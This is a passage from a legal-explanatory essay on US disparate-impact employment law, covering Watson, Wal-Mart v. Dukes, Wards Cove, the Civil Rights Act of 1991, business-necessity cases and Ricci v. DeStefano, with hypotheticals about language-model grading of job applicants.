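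Four appeals courts allowed disparate-impact claims against subjective decisions, two refused them, and in another four, including the Fifth Circuit, different panels had given conflicting answers. This count comes from the US Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae*, which urged the Supreme Court to take the case and rule for the bank.

The Department argued that the Court had applied disparate impact only to fixed requirements, such as tests, minimum heights and a rule against hiring drug users, and had asked about motive when someone exercised judgment. In *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), for example, a superintendent hired only people who were recommended or whom he knew to be experienced, and the Court declined to treat this like a test. The Department reasoned that a supervisor's choice, unlike a test, depends on the person making it, so a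 court should ask why he made it.

In June 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for Watson. All eight justices who took part agreed that disparate impact can apply to subjective decisions. Justice O'Connor's main reason was that employers could otherwise evade *Griggs* easily. Suppose the parcel company with the reading test added a five-minute interview and let a manager make the final choice. The manager could give the test almost as much weight as before, but if subjective decisions were exempt, a rejected applicant would have to prove intentional discrimination. The Court was also concerned about stereotypes that influence supervisors without their realizing it.

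This answers the Department's distinction well. Each supervisor's choice is personal, but the bank's decision to leave promotions to supervisors was a general policy that applied to every candidate. The bank could instead have given supervisors a list of required skills or had several people interview each candidate. The holding opened discretion to challenge but did not make it unlawful.

### The plurality's safeguards

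Only four justices, including O'Connor, supported the rest of her opinion, on how to prove such a case. Like Blackmun in *Albemarle* and Powell in *Teal*, she feared that employers would adopt quotas to avoid lawsuits. She thought that covering subjective decisions could increase this risk, because an employer can defend a typing test with data on typists but may struggle to prove that a supervisor's impression of someone was job-related. The Justice Department had also predicted quotas.

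The plurality thought strict standards of proof would prevent this. First, the plaintiff would have to identify the specific practice responsible for the disparity. At the bank, that practice might be the yearly ratings, the supervisors' unguided choices or the inconsistent use of experience, and evidence against one would not necessarily count against another.

Watson would also need sound statistics showing that the practice caused the disparity. The four promotions alone could not show this. If 13% of the candidates for each job had been Black and the bank had chosen at random, white candidates would have gotten all four jobs about 57% of the time. The hiring figures were much stronger, but they concerned applicants to the bank, not tellers seeking promotion to supervisor. The ratings were more relevant, although the bank said it had relied mostly on experience.

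The plurality would let a court consider the cost of any less discriminatory alternative the plaintiff proposed. A panel of trained interviewers might be reasonable for a national bank but a burden for one with 80 employees. Finally, an employer would not need a formal validation study. It would only have to produce evidence of a legitimate business reason, and the burden of persuasion would stay with the plaintiff.

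Justice Blackmun, joined by Brennan and Marshall, objected to this last point. He argued that *Griggs* and *Albemarle* had required the employer to prove business necessity, and that the plurality had borrowed its lighter burden from disparate-treatment cases. In those cases the plaintiff's initial evidence only raises a suspicion about the employer's motive, which the employer can answer by giving another reason for its decision. In a disparate-impact case the plaintiff has already shown that the practice harms her group, and a plausible reason for using it does not rebut that evidence.

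Blackmun had the better reading of the precedents. Even the Justice Department, which supported the bank, had told the Court that an employer in a disparate-impact case "must show" a demonstrable relationship to job performance, and had complained about how much proof this took. If employers had only needed to produce a reason, they could have defended subjective decisions easily, and the Department would have had less cause to predict quotas. A majority nevertheless adopted the plurality's burdens in 1989, but Congress put the burden of persuasion back on employers in 1991.

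Watson did not win her case in the Supreme Court, which left the lower courts to assess her statistics. That September, in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Fifth Circuit denied both sides' requests for judgment and returned the case to the trial court.

### Validating an interview

The argument about quotas depended on the premise that employers could not validate subjective methods. The American Psychological Association (1987) disputed this, telling the Court that psychologists routinely validated interviews, supervisors' ratings and experience requirements with the same strategies they used for written tests. It took no position on whether disparate impact should apply.

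One interview method used questions based on examples of especially good and bad behavior on the job. A bank might ask how a candidate would handle a customer who insists that a teller has shortchanged him. Two or more interviewers separately scored each answer on a five-point scale, with sample answers for the top and bottom scores. The scores predicted later job performance for both women and Black employees. Later research, including Sackett and colleagues' 2022 estimates, has supported the psychologists' view of structured interviews.

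The bank had done nothing like this. Its rating form listed 12 qualities but defined only "stability" and "drive", and it defined "drive" simply as "ambition". The psychologists recommended descriptions that someone could check, such as "knows how to check account balance" instead of "job knowledge". They also cited a review of 74 studies in which white supervisors had rated white employees significantly higher than Black ones. The effect was more likely where few workers were Black, as at the bank, and one study of a well-integrated workplace had not found it.

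The association had an interest in the outcome, since more than 2,500 of its members belonged to its industrial psychology division and many of them did this sort of work. It also made validation sound easier than it would have been for a bank that promotes only a few tellers a year. The association answered that a small employer could rely on evidence from similar jobs elsewhere. The bank could at least have analyzed the supervisor's job and written down what it was looking for, neither of which requires statistics.

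### Wal-Mart v. Dukes: discretion in 3,400 stores

*Watson* allowed challenges to discretion, but *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011) made them much harder to bring on behalf of a large group. Betty Dukes and two other women sued Wal-Mart on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former female employees. Store managers could raise hourly workers' pay within set limits and use their own criteria to choose people for the first step toward management. The women claimed that managers used this discretion in favor of men. The US Supreme Court ruled that the employees could not sue as one class, without deciding whether the claim was true.

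The federal rule on class actions requires members' claims to share a question whose answer would resolve something central to all of them at once. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, found no such question. He accepted *Watson*'s holding that a policy of discretion can be the basis of a disparate-impact claim. But he described Wal-Mart's as "a policy against having uniform employment practices", in a passage quoted by Gibson Dunn (2011), Wal-Mart's law firm. He thought it unlikely that thousands of managers would use their discretion in the same way "without some common direction".

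Suppose a chain has ten stores of equal size. Managers at five of them promote 20% of the men and 10% of the women, and managers at the other five promote 15% of each. The chain as a whole promotes 17.5% of men and 12.5% of women, an impact ratio of 0.71. That ratio includes the women at the second five stores, even though their own managers' decisions had no adverse impact.

To fill this gap, the women offered testimony from a sociologist that Wal-Mart's corporate culture made it vulnerable to bias, but he could not estimate how many decisions stereotypes had affected. They also offered about 120 women's accounts of discrimination, one for every 12,500 class members. As Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Supreme Court Denies Certification of Nationwide Gender Discrimination Class Action Against Wal-Mart* notes, they did not claim that the company had used a biased test, which could have raised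 the same question for the whole class.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three others disagreed with Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion that the employees' claims lacked a common question. Ginsburg thought that letting managers use their own discretion was itself the common practice, and that a court could ask once whether it caused the company's disparities. Her view is closer to the spirit of *Watson*, where the plaintiff challenged the bank's policy of letting supervisors decide. But the bank had a small group of supervisors in one place, while Wal-Mart had managers across the country. Scalia reasonably doubted that they all behaved alike, and a national average could not show that they did.

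All nine justices agreed that the women had sought back pay under the wrong part of the class-action rule. Wal-Mart was entitled to contest each woman's back pay individually, so a court could not try a sample of claims and apply the results to everyone else.

Employees can still challenge discretionary decisions individually, or as a group if they can show that their managers acted alike, perhaps within one store or district. But a cashier who lost a small raise may have a good claim that is worth less than the fee of the statistician she needs to prove it.

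### A language model that grades answers

Suppose a hotel chain records applicants' answers to interview questions and has a language model grade each person from 1 to 10 for "fit". The Justice Department's distinction between objective and subjective criteria would be hard to apply here, because the model receives the same instructions for every applicant but makes a judgment that has no answer key. After *Watson*, a court does not need to decide which kind of criterion the grade is, because disparate impact covers both.

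The applicant needs to say what the practice is, and "the hotel uses AI" would be too vague. A better description would include the interview questions, the instructions given to the model, the grade and any cut-off, because changing any of these could change the result. If Black applicants do as well as white applicants on a grade for knowledge of hotel work but much worse on a grade for fit, the fit grade is the practice to challenge.

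"Fit" has the same defect as "drive" on the bank's form, because nobody has defined it. The American Psychological Association warned that numbers had given the bank's ratings "the appearance of objectivity", and a model's grade of 7.4 could mislead people in the same way. The hotel's grades would be easier to defend if it first studied the receptionist's job and then had the model compare answers with written examples of good and bad ones. It should also submit the same answers several times, because a grade that changes from 5 to 8 for the same words can't reliably measure anything about the applicant.

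The hotel would still be responsible if it bought the model from a vendor. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents workers, cites a 1977 appeals ruling for the principle that an employer can be liable for using a test that an outside consultant developed.

### A manager free to ignore the score

The hotel might say that the model decides nothing, because managers see the grade and can ignore it. In *Watson*, the Court refused to let employers avoid disparate impact claims in a similar way. Plaintiffs can still challenge a test when a discretionary step follows it, but that step makes it harder to tell whether the test or the managers' discretion caused the adverse impact.

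Suppose 200 white and 200 Black people apply, and the model recommends 100 of the white applicants and 60 of the Black applicants. Managers follow its advice nine times out of ten for both groups, whether or not it is favorable. They will advance 100 white and 68 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.68. The disparity came from the model, even though the managers were free to disagree with it.

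Now suppose the model recommends 100 applicants from each group. Managers advance all of them, plus 40 low-scoring white applicants but only 10 low-scoring Black applicants. The totals are 140 and 110, for an impact ratio of 0.79. The model's recommendations had no adverse impact, so the practice to challenge is the managers' power to override them. If there is evidence that managers made these exceptions because of race, the exceptions are also disparate treatment.

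An employer can distinguish these cases only if it keeps both the original score and the manager's decision. The final choices alone would show a disparity in each case, but not where it arose.

### Whether one model is a common policy

Wal-Mart's managers each used their own judgment. If the hotel chain uses one model with the same instructions and cut-off in every city, rejected applicants for the same job have much more in common than the women in *Dukes* did. A court could decide once for all of them whether the grade has an adverse impact and whether it predicts good work as a receptionist. The model would be much like the biased test that was missing from the case against Wal-Mart. Employers that replace local discretion with central software may therefore make their decisions more consistent and also make it easier for applicants to sue them as a group.

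A shared model will not always be enough. The chain might use it for cooks as well as receptionists, and under *Albemarle* evidence about one job may not justify its use for another. The chain might also have replaced the model halfway through the year. If managers can override the grade, applicants would need evidence that most managers followed it. With that evidence, the grade could supply the "common direction" that Scalia found lacking. Disputes over each person's back pay would remain in any case.

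The difficulty grows when the defendant is a vendor whose customers choose their own settings. In 2025, however, a judge let an age-discrimination claim against Workday proceed collectively under a more lenient standard than the class-action rule. At the other extreme, a chain might let its managers write their own instructions for a general-purpose chatbot to grade applicants. The same model would grade every applicant, but one manager might ask it about experience with guests and another about "energy". That chain could make much the same argument as Wal-Mart.

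## Wards Cove and the Civil Rights Act of 1991: who must prove what

A year after *Watson*, five justices adopted its plurality's views on proof in *Wards Cove*. Two companies ran canneries in remote parts of Alaska that opened only for the summer salmon runs. The unskilled workers on the canning lines were mostly Filipinos, hired through a union local, and Alaska Natives, most of them from nearby villages. During the winter, the companies' offices in Washington and Oregon hired for the other jobs, which ranged from engineer and boat captain to cook and bookkeeper. Those workers were mostly white, and nearly all their jobs paid more than the canning work. The two groups slept in separate dormitories and ate in separate mess halls.

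Nonwhite cannery workers sued in 1974 over practices including nepotism, separate hiring channels and not promoting from within. Their evidence included a foreman's 1971 letter telling a student that the company's cannery labor was "either Eskimo or Filipino". The lower courts still found no proof of intentional discrimination, so only the disparate-impact claims were at issue when the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* in June 1989.

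### The wrong comparison

The appeals court had found a prima facie case because nonwhite workers held a high percentage of the cannery jobs and a low percentage of the better jobs. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, held that this comparison could not show an adverse impact in hiring for the better jobs. He wrote that the workers should have compared the people in those jobs with the qualified people in the labor market, or with qualified applicants.

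At one cannery, 52% of the cannery workers were nonwhite, but only about 15% of new office hires were. Those figures alone don't show that office hiring was skewed against nonwhite applicants. If only 12% of the qualified applicants for office jobs were nonwhite, the company was hiring them at a higher rate than white applicants. Justice White also noted that the companies could shrink the disparity by no longer filling cannery jobs through the union, without changing how they hired for any of the better jobs.

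This reasoning is convincing for doctors and engineers but weaker for the unskilled jobs outside the canning lines, which many cannery workers could presumably have done. The companies wanted to use the general population of Alaska, the Pacific Northwest and California as the comparison group. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that many of those people would never take a seasonal job in remote Alaska, whereas the cannery workers already had. News of the better jobs also spread by word of mouth among people who lived apart from the cannery workers. If that kept qualified workers from applying, figures on applicants would not show the problem. White accepted in a footnote that the analysis would change if the companies' own practices had deterred people from applying, and Stevens accepted that the internal comparison might not be enough by itself.

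### Three rulings for employers

White sent the case back with instructions that made it harder for the workers to win. They would have to show that specific practices had caused the disparity. *Teal* had established that a balanced workforce does not excuse an exam with an adverse impact, and White reasoned that an unbalanced workforce does not prove a violation either. The workers would need separate evidence for each practice, including nepotism and the preference for rehiring past employees.

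White thought plaintiffs could get this evidence because courts give them broad access to employers' files, and because the Uniform Guidelines require employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each group. He conceded in a footnote that some of the record-keeping rules exempted seasonal jobs, as most of these were. Blackmun, dissenting, thought such proof would be impossible in this case.

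The majority also made it easier for employers to justify a practice. It would be lawful if it "serves, in a significant way, the legitimate employment goals of the employer". A flimsy reason was not enough, but the practice did not have to be essential.

Finally, the employer would only have to produce evidence of this justification, while the burden of persuasion stayed with the workers. White argued that Title VII forbids discrimination "because of" race, so the plaintiff must prove that race was the reason. He said that earlier opinions referring to the employer's "burden of proof" meant only a burden of production. Stevens answered that business necessity is an affirmative defense, like an excuse in an ordinary injury case. A pedestrian must prove that a driver hit her, but if the driver claims he had an excuse, he must prove it.

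### From the veto to the compromise

In 1990 Congress passed a bill to reverse *Wards Cove* and several other rulings. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it that October because he thought it would push employers into hiring quotas, a fear Blackmun, Powell and O'Connor had also expressed. But he agreed that employers should bear the burden of proof. *Message to the Senate Returning Without Approval the Civil Rights Act* (Bush, 1990) lists this first among his points of agreement with Congress, and a White House statement two days earlier had said that his own bill would also give employers that burden.

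President George H. W. Bush objected to the 1990 civil rights bill's definition of business necessity, which he considered much narrower than the one in *Griggs*. He also complained that plaintiffs often would not have to show that any of the employer's practices had caused a significant disparity. The Senate failed by one vote to override his veto, according to *The Defeat of the Civil Rights Act of 1990* (1991).

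The House tried again in June 1991, although the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1991) had warned of another veto. The bill passed by 273 votes to 158, 15 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Civil Rights Legislation* (1991), the president's press secretary called it a quota bill and welcomed the number of votes against it.

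Bush signed a compromise that November. It requires plaintiffs to identify a particular practice, with one exception, and does not define business necessity. An early Senate version had defined it as a "manifest relationship" to the actual work or to other behavior important to the job. In *El v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, Judge Ambro (2007) concluded that members of Congress "simply could not agree on a precise definition". They agreed only to overrule *Wards Cove* and bring back the Court's earlier decisions, which conflicted somewhat with one another.

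Congress also tried to stop judges from using senators' speeches to fill the gap. The Act allows courts to consult only one short memorandum as legislative history on these questions, and that memorandum defines business necessity only by reference to *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Supporters of a strict standard and supporters of a lenient one both claimed victory.

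The cannery workers did not benefit from the 1991 Act because section 402(b) exempts disparate-impact cases that were filed before March 1975 and first decided after October 1983, as theirs was.

### Section 703(k) clause by clause

The 1991 Act restored some of the earlier law, kept part of *Wards Cove* and left other questions open. The EEOC's *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991) contains the text as Congress passed it.

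| Question | Before *Wards Cove* | *Wards Cove* | 1991 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the plaintiff identify a particular practice? | Disputed | Yes | Yes, unless the parts of the process cannot be separated |
| Who has the burden of persuasion on business necessity? | The employer, though four justices disagreed in *Watson* | The plaintiff | The employer |
| How strong must the justification be? | "Business necessity" or a "manifest relationship" to the job | Serves legitimate goals in a significant way | Job-related and consistent with business necessity, without a definition |
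| What must an alternative do? | Serve the employer's interests without a similar racial effect | Serve them equally well, taking account of cost | Whatever the law required on June 4, 1989 |

Clause (k)(1)(A)(i) sets out the first two steps of a disparate-impact case. Because the clause uses the word "demonstrates," the plaintiff bears the burdens of production and persuasion on adverse impact, and the employer bears both on its justification. An employer that proves a practice did not cause the disparity does not have to justify the practice.

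The justification has two parts. The practice must be "job related for the position in question", so Duke Power could not defend its tests today by claiming that they improved its workforce in general. It must also be "consistent with business necessity". This second requirement should add something to the first, or Congress would not have needed it. But "consistent with" is weaker than "required by", the phrase Congress used for the same defense in two nearby clauses. The text gives some support to both the strict and lenient readings.

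At the third step, clause (k)(1)(A)(ii) requires the plaintiff to show an alternative practice that the employer "refuses to adopt". The plaintiff needs to show this only if the employer has first proved business necessity, as the Justice Department argued in an appeal brief. Congress tied this step to the law as it existed on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision, and so restored the law under *Albemarle*. This did not clearly stop courts from considering cost, because the *Watson* plurality had already said they could.

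The word "refuses" is harder to interpret. The Boston police officers who had shown that a hair test for cocaine had an adverse impact returned to the First Circuit two years later. They proposed that the department keep the hair test but follow each positive result with random urine tests before firing anyone. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, Judge Kayatta (2016) held that the hair test was justified, partly because nobody disputed the negative results, which covered more than 98% of those tested. But he also held that a jury could find that the officers' alternative would have served the department equally well and cleared some people who had not used cocaine.

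Kayatta then considered what counts as refusing an alternative. If refusal required the employer to know that the alternative would work and cause less harm, the third step would amount to proving intentional discrimination. He rejected that reading, and with it the narrow meaning of "pretext" that *Albemarle* had left possible. He did not decide whether someone must propose the alternative or whether it need only be available. Both sides relied on Seventh Circuit cases that required giving the employer an opportunity to adopt the alternative, so he followed those. The officers' expert had described the urine tests in a 2003 affidavit, so only officers punished after the department received it could win. A rejected applicant who knows of a better way to use an employer's software should therefore propose it early and in writing.

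Under the one exemption in 703(k), a rule against employing people who currently and knowingly use illegal drugs is unlawful only if the employer adopts or applies it with intent to discriminate.

### When the parts cannot be separated

The exception to the particular-practice requirement is in (k)(1)(B)(i). If the plaintiff can show the court that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

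Paetzold and Willborn's *Deconstructing Disparate Impact* discusses how hard it is for plaintiffs to prove causation when an employer screens people with two or more practices at once. For example, 40 of 100 Black applicants might lack a diploma and the same 40 fail a reading test, while every white applicant has a diploma and passes. Dropping either requirement alone would not let anyone else in, so the employer could say that neither one caused the disparity. A court could still compare the two groups' pass rates on each requirement if the employer kept each result, but not if it recorded only the final rejections.

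The permitted memorandum gives the example of height and weight requirements that an employer uses together to measure strength. The example comes from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the Supreme Court rejected such requirements for prison guards. An opaque hiring model is similar because it combines many inputs into one score that supposedly measures how well someone will do the job. An input may also have no fixed effect on the score, because its effect can depend on the other inputs. For example, a model might penalize a two-year gap in employment heavily for a recent graduate and hardly at all for someone with 20 years of experience.

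An employer could reply that software is easier to analyze piece by piece than human judgment. A model can score the same application twice with only the address changed, and its developer can retrain it without addresses, whereas a supervisor cannot forget an applicant and judge her again. If each input can be tested this way, the employer would argue, the elements are capable of separation and the plaintiff must identify which one caused the disparate impact.

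But testing inputs one by one can miss the cause of a disparity. Suppose a model advances 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and its inputs include home address and high school, which are closely related. Removing either input alone and retraining the model leaves the gap at 20 percentage points, because the model then relies more on the other. Removing both reduces the gap to 5 points. Separate tests would therefore show no effect from either input, even though together they account for 15 of the 20 points. Testing them as a pair would reveal this, but a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible combinations.

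Secrecy alone does not make a model inseparable. If a vendor could analyze the inputs but won't disclose them, the plaintiff should ask the court to order disclosure. The exception also fits poorly where a system has distinct stages, such as a question about work permits, a score and a cut-off, and logs who failed at each one. It fits best where a language model reads a whole application and returns one grade, because there is no fixed list of inputs to remove.

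A plaintiff may not need the exception. In *Teal*, the Court treated a whole written exam as the practice, and the plaintiffs did not have to show which questions had caused the gap. By the same reasoning, the model's score is a particular practice, however the model computes it. This seems the better view, at least where the employer uses the score as it would use an exam result.

Treating the whole model as one practice can also help the employer. The model might predict performance well from applicants' skills but also use their addresses, which predict nothing and cause most of the gap between groups. The employer could then justify the score as a whole. The plaintiff would do better to challenge the use of addresses separately, or to propose the same model without them as a less discriminatory alternative.

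### Minimum qualifications or better performance

Congress did not define business necessity, so the appeals courts have had to. The strictest definition comes from a case about transit police in Philadelphia. In 1991 their employer, SEPTA, began requiring applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6% of men and 6.7% of women passed, an impact ratio of 0.12.

SEPTA's consultant asked experienced officers what the job required. They suggested covering a mile in full gear in just under 12 minutes, but he rejected this standard because he thought anyone could meet it. Many serving officers failed the fitness test, and SEPTA promoted some of them anyway. It also hired one woman by mistake after she failed the run, and later commended her for outstanding work. SEPTA's experts found that fitter officers made more arrests, and the trial judge accepted this as enough to justify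 the test.

In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), Judge Mansmann disagreed, holding that a cut-off with an adverse impact must measure the "minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job in question". Evidence that "more is better" could justify any cut-off, however high, and so allow an employer to exclude nearly all women. Judge Weis dissented because he thought employers should have a lighter burden where public safety is at stake.

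On remand, the trial judge ruled for SEPTA again, and this time the Third Circuit agreed, keeping its strict formula but upholding the test. In one study, people who passed the run met 12 job standards at rates of 70% to 90%, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed. Judge Barry (2002), in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, accepted that "minimum" meant likely to be able to do the job, not just having some chance of doing it. She added that nearly all the women who trained for the run could pass after moderate training. Judge Theodore McKee dissented, pointing to the officers who had failed the standard without any demonstrated harm to the public.

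The same court relaxed its formula further in 2007. A SEPTA contractor had fired Douglas El, who drove disabled passengers, because of a murder conviction from 40 years earlier, when he was 15. Ambro wrote that a hiring policy must identify who can do the job "accurately—but not perfectly", and adapted this standard to the risk that a driver might attack a passenger. SEPTA's own staff could not explain why some crimes led to a lifetime ban and others to a seven-year ban. El still lost, because SEPTA's experts testified that even people with very old violent convictions posed a somewhat higher risk, and he offered no expert of his own. Ambro wrote that Title VII does not measure how carefully an employer made its policy. An employer that adopted a requirement on a hunch can therefore defend it with evidence found later, a possibility that *Griggs* had left open.

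The First Circuit is more lenient. Boston promoted police officers to sergeant in order of their combined scores on a written exam and a rating of education and experience. In 2005 it promoted 9 of 224 Black and Hispanic candidates and 57 of 401 others, an impact ratio of 0.28. The city's own expert thought the written exam alone did not cover enough of the job, but that adding the rating made the process "minimally valid". Kayatta (2016), in *Lopez v. City of Lawrence*, accepted this and described a selection practice as valid if it "materially enhances" the employer's ability to pick people who are likely to perform better. A dissent argued that the city had not shown that its studies of the sergeant's job were reliable or that the exams tested a representative set of critical skills.

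The two approaches could produce different results for the same software. Suppose a call center rejects every applicant the software scores below 80, and its data show that agents who scored 80 or more resolve 85% of calls and those who scored 60 to 79 resolve 75%. Under *Lopez*, the center has a good argument, because the score helps it choose better agents. Under *Lanning*, it would have to explain why someone who resolves 75% of calls can't do the job successfully.

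The courts may disagree less than this example suggests. *Lanning* concerned a fixed cut-off, while Boston had to choose among many passing candidates for a few vacancies. Ambro also wrote that an employer may hire the applicant most likely to succeed. For cut-offs, *Lanning* still seems closer to the statute, because the *Lopez* standard, taken alone, gives the word "necessity" very little effect. The Justice Department has since proposed its own reading in its 2026 opinion.

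### Back pay but no damages

The 1991 Act lets people who prove intentional discrimination under Title VII recover compensatory damages for harms such as emotional distress, and punitive damages if the employer acted with malice or reckless indifference. Section 102 expressly excludes disparate-impact claims, so someone who wins only on disparate impact can get back pay and a court order, but not these damages.

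Proving intentional discrimination can greatly increase what a worker recovers. Suppose an employer with 600 workers unlawfully rejects a woman for a job paying $4,000 a month, and she immediately finds another paying $3,000. If the court rules 20 months later, her back pay is about $20,000, however much distress the rejection caused. If she proves that the employer intentionally rejected her because she is a woman, she could receive up to $300,000 more. The limit is $50,000 for employers with 100 workers or fewer. Workers who prove intentional race discrimination can instead use an older statute, section 1981, to which these limits do not apply.

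The Act also lets either side demand a jury if the plaintiff seeks compensatory or punitive damages under it. A plaintiff with evidence of intent therefore has good reason to claim both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Plaintiffs suing over software will often lack that evidence, which leaves them with back pay and a court order as possible remedies. An order to stop using a model could matter more than one applicant's back pay, because it would also protect later applicants.

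## Ricci v. DeStefano: changing a test because of its racial results

An employer that notices a test's adverse impact may want to drop or change the test before anyone sues. New Haven, Connecticut, refused to use the results of two fire department exams for this reason in 2004, and firefighters who had scored well sued the city for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four and limited what employers may do about a test once they have seen its racial results.

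### The exams

In late 2003, 118 firefighters took exams for promotion to captain or lieutenant. The city had paid a consulting firm, Industrial/Organizational Solutions (IOS), $100,000 to write them. IOS interviewed officers, rode along with them and surveyed most of them about their work, deliberately oversampling minority firefighters. It then wrote a 100-question multiple-choice test for each rank, using manuals and procedures that the fire chief had approved. In an oral exam, candidates explained to three assessors how they would handle hypothetical situations. The written test counted for 60% of the score and the oral exam for 40%, as the firefighters' union contract required.

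| Exam and group | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain, white | 16 of 25 | 64.0% | | |
| Captain, Black | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Lieutenant, white | 25 of 43 | 58.1% | | |
| Lieutenant, Black | 6 of 19 | 31.6% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 3 of 15 | 20.0% | 0.34 | 2.5 |

Every impact ratio is far below four-fifths, but only the gap for Hispanic lieutenant candidates exceeds two standard deviations. A court that required statistical significance might have doubted the other gaps. The issue never arose because the firefighters who sued accepted that the city faced a prima facie case of disparate impact.

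The rankings mattered more than the pass rates because the city charter's "rule of three" required New Haven to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers left on the list. The eight lieutenant vacancies could therefore go only to the top ten candidates, who were all white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the seven captain vacancies. The highest-ranked Black candidates were 13th for lieutenant and 15th for captain.

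The city's Civil Service Board held five public meetings on whether to certify the results. Some firefighters threatened to sue if it did, and others if it didn't. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, said he had spent more than $1,000 to buy the study materials and pay a neighbor to read them onto tape, and had studied 8 to 13 hours a day. Christopher Hornick, a psychologist whose firm competed with IOS, said other methods would identify better officers with less adverse impact, but he called the exams "reasonably good" and suggested certifying the results. The board split two to two, so the results were not certified and the city promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

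### A strong basis in evidence

The trial judge ruled for the city, reasoning that wanting to avoid a test with a disparate impact is not an intent to discriminate, and that the city had treated everyone alike by discarding all the results. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, answered that although the city's aim was to avoid liability, it had rejected the results because of the successful candidates' race, which is disparate treatment unless the law provides a justification.

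The parties disagreed about whether fear of a disparate-impact suit could justify discarding the test results. The firefighters argued that it never could, or that it could only if the employer had actually violated the disparate-impact rule. Kennedy thought an absolute ban would ignore Congress's decision in 1991 to prohibit both kinds of discrimination, and that requiring an actual violation would stop employers from fixing problems until they were certain they had broken the law. The city and the federal government argued that a good-faith belief was enough. Kennedy thought this would encourage employers to throw out good tests "at the slightest hint of disparate impact", which would amount to a quota system.

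Justice Kennedy chose an intermediate standard, borrowed from constitutional cases about racial preferences. An employer may change or discard a test because of its racial results only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Adverse impact alone is far from enough, because an employer with a job-related test can still win. New Haven needed strong evidence that it would lose at the second step, on business necessity, or at the third, on alternatives.

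Justice Kennedy found no strong basis in evidence that the exams were unrelated to the jobs or that the city had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. IOS, the company that designed the exams, had studied the jobs carefully, and the only outside witness with firefighting experience, a retired captain, thought the questions were relevant. The city had never asked IOS for a technical report on the exams, although their contract provided for one.

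The city also proposed three alternatives. If the written test had counted for 30% and the oral exam for 70%, Black candidates could have competed for the open jobs, but Kennedy saw no evidence that this weighting would pick equally good officers. Banding would have rounded scores to whole numbers and given tied candidates the same rank. Kennedy held that adopting it after seeing the results, to move minority candidates up, would be illegal rescoring. Hornick had recommended an assessment center, where candidates act out typical tasks, but Kennedy found no good evidence that one had been available for the 2003 exams.

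The Court ruled for the firefighters without a trial. Kennedy added that if Black candidates later sued over the exams, the city could defend itself by showing that discarding the results would have exposed it to disparate-treatment liability. Title VII contains no such defense, and the Court didn't need to create one to decide the case. The defense would also let one group's lawsuit defeat a claim that another group never had a chance to argue.

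### Ginsburg's dissent

Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, saw no conflict between Title VII's bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact. She reasoned that Congress had told employers to give up exclusionary tests they could not justify, so an employer that dropped such a test for good reason was not discriminating "because of" race. She would have required the employer to have good cause to believe that the test would fail a business necessity challenge. A racial gap alone would not be good cause, and if an employer repeatedly rejected test results, a court could infer that it simply wanted a racial balance.

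Ginsburg thought Kennedy had taken his standard from the wrong cases. In one, a school board had laid off white teachers while keeping minority teachers with less seniority. In another, a city had reserved a share of its contracting work for minority-owned firms. New Haven had given nobody a preference, and no one had been promoted in the plaintiffs' place. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court had let an employer count a woman's sex in her favor when choosing between her and a man with a slightly higher interview score. Ginsburg reasoned that if this was lawful, so was declining to use a doubtful exam.

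She also argued that the new standard would discourage employers from correcting their own mistakes. To defend itself, an employer would have to show that its test was not job-related or that it had refused a better one, which is close to proving that it broke the law. The firefighters' hard work did not change her mind, because she thought they could legitimately expect promotion only if the exam was legitimate.

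Much of Justice Ginsburg's dissent was about whether the exams were a good way to choose fire officers. In the early 1970s, only one of the department's 107 officers was Black, and in 2003 only one of its 21 captains was. The formula that gave the written exam 60% of the weight and the oral exam 40% came from a union contract about 20 years old, and the city had not asked whether it identified good officers. Fire officers must lead people in danger, but a representative of IOS, the company that designed the exams, admitted that they had not tried to measure "command presence". He also admitted that an assessment center, which simulates the job, probably would have measured it better. In a 1996 survey, nearly two-thirds of municipalities used such centers, and those that still used written exams typically gave them 30% of the weight. For security reasons, New Haven had also barred anyone in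 its fire department from checking the questions in advance, so some of them did not fit local practice.

Ginsburg had a convincing answer on the 30/70 weighting. She argued that the city could have chosen a better formula at the start, and noted that nobody was asking to rescore the exams. Plaintiffs use alternatives this way at the third step of a disparate-impact case, where it doesn't matter whether the employer could lawfully rescore an old test.

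Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that the city's stated reason might have been false, citing evidence that the mayor wanted to please a politically powerful pastor who opposed the results. Ginsburg replied that the board, not the mayor, had made the decision, and that both members who voted no had sworn they were trying to obey the law. One of them said at the time, "I originally was going to vote to certify", but had come to doubt the test after hearing the testimony. That is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's statement that the city acted "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white". Even if Kennedy's standard was right, the conflicting evidence justified a trial. Ginsburg noted that the Court's refusal to send the case back also denied the city a chance to argue that it had relied in good faith on EEOC guidelines, which would have been a complete defense under section 713(b).

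### What employers may still do

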